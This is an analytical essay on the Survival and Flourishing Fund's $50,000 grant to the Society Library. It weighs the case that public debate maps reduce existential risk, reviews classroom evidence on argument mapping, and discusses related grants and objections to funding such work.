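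At least one evaluator from an earlier SFF round wanted work like the Society Library's. He wrote in early 2022 that someone needed to find out what people working on important problems actually believed, and why, and make it common knowledge. He thought similar work on more ordinary questions would be valuable too, but warned that projects taking one side of a heated political dispute had no chance. A neutral debate map fits what he wanted and avoids taking sides, though there is no sign that he evaluated the Society Library.

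A later version of Tallinn's priorities was more specific about AI policy, listing data-centre certification, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and a global off-switch. Members of a veto committee would have to weigh competing arguments, but the rest of the list has little to do with debate maps. Tallinn has since said that the page was more than a year old and badly needed an update. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 announcement, Speculators still weigh his priorities alongside the fund's mission and their own reasoning.

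Joyce describes a broader purpose. She wants committees and officials to see the whole debate before they decide, and the public to have the same material. She has also offered her method to people working on AI risk, but most of her case is about better decisions in general, on subjects from power plants to pandemics. That case would appeal just as much to donors who aren't concerned about extinction.

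### From debate maps to lower risk

Joyce's purpose and Tallinn's both involve collective epistemics, meaning how well groups and societies form accurate beliefs and reason together. Some existential-risk funders explicitly support such indirect work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, said its existential-risk grants aimed to help humanity win a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom to manage it. Its programme areas included protecting collaboration as well as reducing risks directly.

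Applied to the Society Library, the argument has four steps:

1. Managing grave risks takes collective decisions, such as whether to restrict a technology.
2. People make these decisions badly when the relevant arguments are scattered or distorted.
3. Debate maps improve the judgement of people who use them.
4. That improvement reaches the people who decide.

The need for collective decisions is the easiest part to accept, because nearly every policy on Tallinn's later list would require governments to act. A single laboratory can't, for example, impose a liability law on its competitors.

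The claim about scattered arguments is plausible but harder to test. Joyce's team found nine positions on Diablo Canyon where people usually talk about two. That is decent evidence that public debate leaves things out, but not that the omissions lead to worse decisions. Officials may already know the missing arguments and choose badly for other reasons, such as pressure from voters or a lack of time.

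Researchers have tested whether argument maps improve reasoning, mostly in university classrooms. There is little evidence for the last step beyond Joyce's own reports that officials and AI companies have approached her.

The argument holds only if all four steps do. If, for illustration, the first is certain and each of the others has an even chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the whole argument has a one-in-eight chance of holding. A donor who thinks extinction is a serious possibility might still consider that chance worth $50,000, but only if a successful map would meaningfully reduce the risk, and nobody has estimated how much it would.

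### What classroom studies found

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) is a study of a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took it in classes of 15. Each week they worked in small groups to diagram the claims, reasons and objections in passages from philosophy papers. They then diagrammed new passages on their own time and received detailed feedback from instructors.

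The comparison group was 56 other first-year students at Princeton. The researchers couldn't assign students to the seminar at random, so they mainly recruited people who had wanted to take it but found it full. This is a sensible substitute for random assignment, although the two groups might still have differed in ways that affected the results.

Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, at the start of the semester and again 85 days later. Seminar students answered an average of 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, while the comparison group gained about 0.5. The gap between the two groups' average gains was about 0.7 standard deviations (*d* = 0.71, 95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04), which is large for an educational intervention.

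Two details make the result look somewhat smaller. The seminar group started with lower scores, and students with lower scores tended to improve more. When the researchers adjusted for this, the seminar's advantage fell from 2.1 questions to 1.5. The effect size also compares the gap with the spread of students' gains. Compared with the spread of starting scores, which was wider, the adjusted advantage is a little under 0.4 standard deviations, which is still a useful improvement from one course.

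The researchers also compared 15 essays by seminar students with 44 by students in a philosophy lecture course. A grader who didn't know who had written them gave the seminar essays clearly higher marks for structure, accuracy and understanding (*d* = 0.87).

The study can't show how much the diagrams themselves helped, because the comparison group didn't receive equivalent training without them. Seminar students also had small classes, weekly feedback and intensive practice in analysing arguments, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this teaching could account for much of the gain.

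Later reviews don't settle the matter. In *Charting the field*, Chang, Lin and Hwang (2025) examined 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education, of which 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. They conclude that robust evidence is still scarce. In *Argumentative Reasoning*, Ricco (2025) is more positive about training people to justify claims and answer objections, and finds compelling evidence that skill in this kind of reasoning is associated with better academic results, such as learning more science and writing better. Those results are very different from deciding what to do about a power plant.

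The effect on public debate would probably be smaller. The Princeton students made their own maps, while most people who use the Society Library would read maps made by someone else. The students also spent roughly 100 hours over the semester, counting classes and problem sets, and few officials would spend that long on one map. LSAT questions have correct answers and no political stakes, so a student has much less to lose by changing their mind than someone who has publicly opposed nuclear power for 20 years.

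The Society Library's analysts are in some ways more like the Princeton students than its readers are, because they spend long hours taking arguments apart. The classroom evidence therefore supports the claim that making a map improves the analysts' reasoning more than it supports the claim that reading one improves a senator's. Only two of the 45 studies that Chang and colleagues reviewed were mainly about using these tools to build up knowledge, probably the category closest to a public library of arguments.

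A better test would give some people a finished map and others the same material in prose. Cullen and colleagues described similar laboratory experiments, though with short passages rather than maps of thousands of items.

### Similar grants

The Society Library wasn't a one-off. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list includes several other groups that try to improve how people discuss or judge difficult questions:

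| Year | Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Constructive Dialogue Institute | $196,000 | Teaching people to talk across differences |
| 2022 | The Society Library | $50,000 | Mapping public debates |
| 2024 | Rootclaim | $400,000 | Estimating the probability of rival explanations for disputed events |
| 2025 | Metaculus | $750,000 | Running a public forecasting site |
| 2026 | Goodheart Labs | $238,000 | AI-written community notes, which add context to social media posts |

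Tallinn funded all five. The Rootclaim grant came from SFF's Initiative Committee rather than an S-Process round, so it is weaker evidence of what independent evaluators wanted. SFF doesn't group these recipients under a heading such as collective epistemics, so the pattern is an outsider's interpretation of the list, though a fairly natural one.

Funding for public reasoning is also a small part of the total. The Constructive Dialogue Institute and the Society Library together received about 2.6 percent of the money in their round, and the Alignment Research Center received nearly nine times as much as the two combined. In 2025, Metaculus, the Plurality Institute and Epistemic Garden received $950,000 between them, or about 2.8 percent. *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that he funded $51 million in grants in 2024, and Rootclaim's $400,000 was less than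 1 percent of that. Tallinn has also said that about half his giving doesn't appear on SFF's list, so the true share could be higher or lower.

SFF broke down its 2025 grants by group of evaluators, which gives a better idea of who wanted them. Of the $750,000 for Metaculus, $665,000 came from the Main Track and $85,000 from the Freedom Track. The Plurality Institute's $100,000 came entirely from the Freedom Track, which had three Recommenders. SFF also added a simulated Recommender that averaged everyone's estimates, and it allocated nothing to either organization. This suggests that grants like these depend on a few enthusiasts, and the Society Library's may have too. It isn't proof that most evaluators saw little value in the two organizations, because the simulated Recommender might have treated them as already funded.

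### The newer case for AI tools

AI has given donors new reasons to fund work on reasoning. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2026 round on human self-enhancement, it argued that individual and collective intelligence had produced antibiotics, vaccines and clean water, and that enhancing human intelligence could help people keep pace with AI. That round was for research on improving human bodies and minds, so a debate map would fit it poorly, but the argument applies to any tool that helps people think better together.

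SFF made a more political case in its Freedom Track, asking for ways to use AI to strengthen human freedom and to prevent governments or companies from concentrating authority. A public library of arguments could help if it let ordinary people examine the case for a policy without relying on whoever was promoting it.

Chang and colleagues note that the success of argument mapping lessons often depends on feedback from skilled instructors, who don't always have time to give it. An AI system could offer that feedback to far more people. Joyce says the Society Library already uses AI for the slow work of building its maps.

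Making debate maps cheaper doesn't get people to read them. Goodheart Labs' community notes have an advantage here because they appear beside posts people are already reading, whereas people have to look for a debate map. But a note has room for only a sentence or two, while a map can include every serious position. AI may help by answering an official's question directly from the map. It would need to show the opposing arguments and link to the sources, or the official would again have to trust a summary.

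### Objections to funding this work

Donors can't easily tell whether a debate map has changed anything. An official who reads one may also talk to colleagues, lobbyists and voters before deciding, and may not remember which of them mattered. Page views would be a poor substitute, since one reader on the right committee could matter more than 10,000 others. Much policy research has the same problem, but the Society Library could measure some intermediate steps. It could give a map to half the staff working on an issue and an ordinary briefing to the rest, then test how accurately each group explains the positions they disagree with. This would cost far less than another large map, and a good result would make the case to donors much stronger.

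Better reasoning can also serve harmful ends. A lobbyist could use a map to find the most persuasive argument for a bad policy, and an AI company could use one to prepare for its critics. Tallinn has said that uncertainty over whether a grant will do good or harm comes up repeatedly in SFF's discussions. Defenders of public maps usually say that opponents can read the same arguments and the best replies to them. That helps in an open debate, but less in a private meeting where only one side has read the map. The danger seems small for a map of a subject like nuclear power, because most of the material is already public.

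The objection about direct safety research is harder to answer. If AI could cause human extinction, it seems strange to fund a library instead of work on making AI safe. Part of the reply is that donors should compare what additional money would do for each group. The Society Library's $50,000 was more than a quarter of its revenue for a year, but would have increased the Alignment Research Center's grant by only about 2 percent. However, the same round included smaller AI projects, such as Modeling Cooperation, which studies competition between AI developers. It received $83,000, and the Society Library's money would have increased that by 60 percent. To prefer the library, a donor would need some confidence in the later steps of the argument, and there is little evidence for those steps.

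Money from donors with strong views on AI might also compromise the Society Library's neutrality. Tallinn has opinions about AI and a financial interest in it. He was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic and describes his approach as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. But his $50,000 was general support, and he is far from the library's only donor. The concern would be much more serious if he paid for a map of the debate over AI regulation. In that case, Joyce could reduce it by asking people who disagree with Tallinn to review the map before publication.
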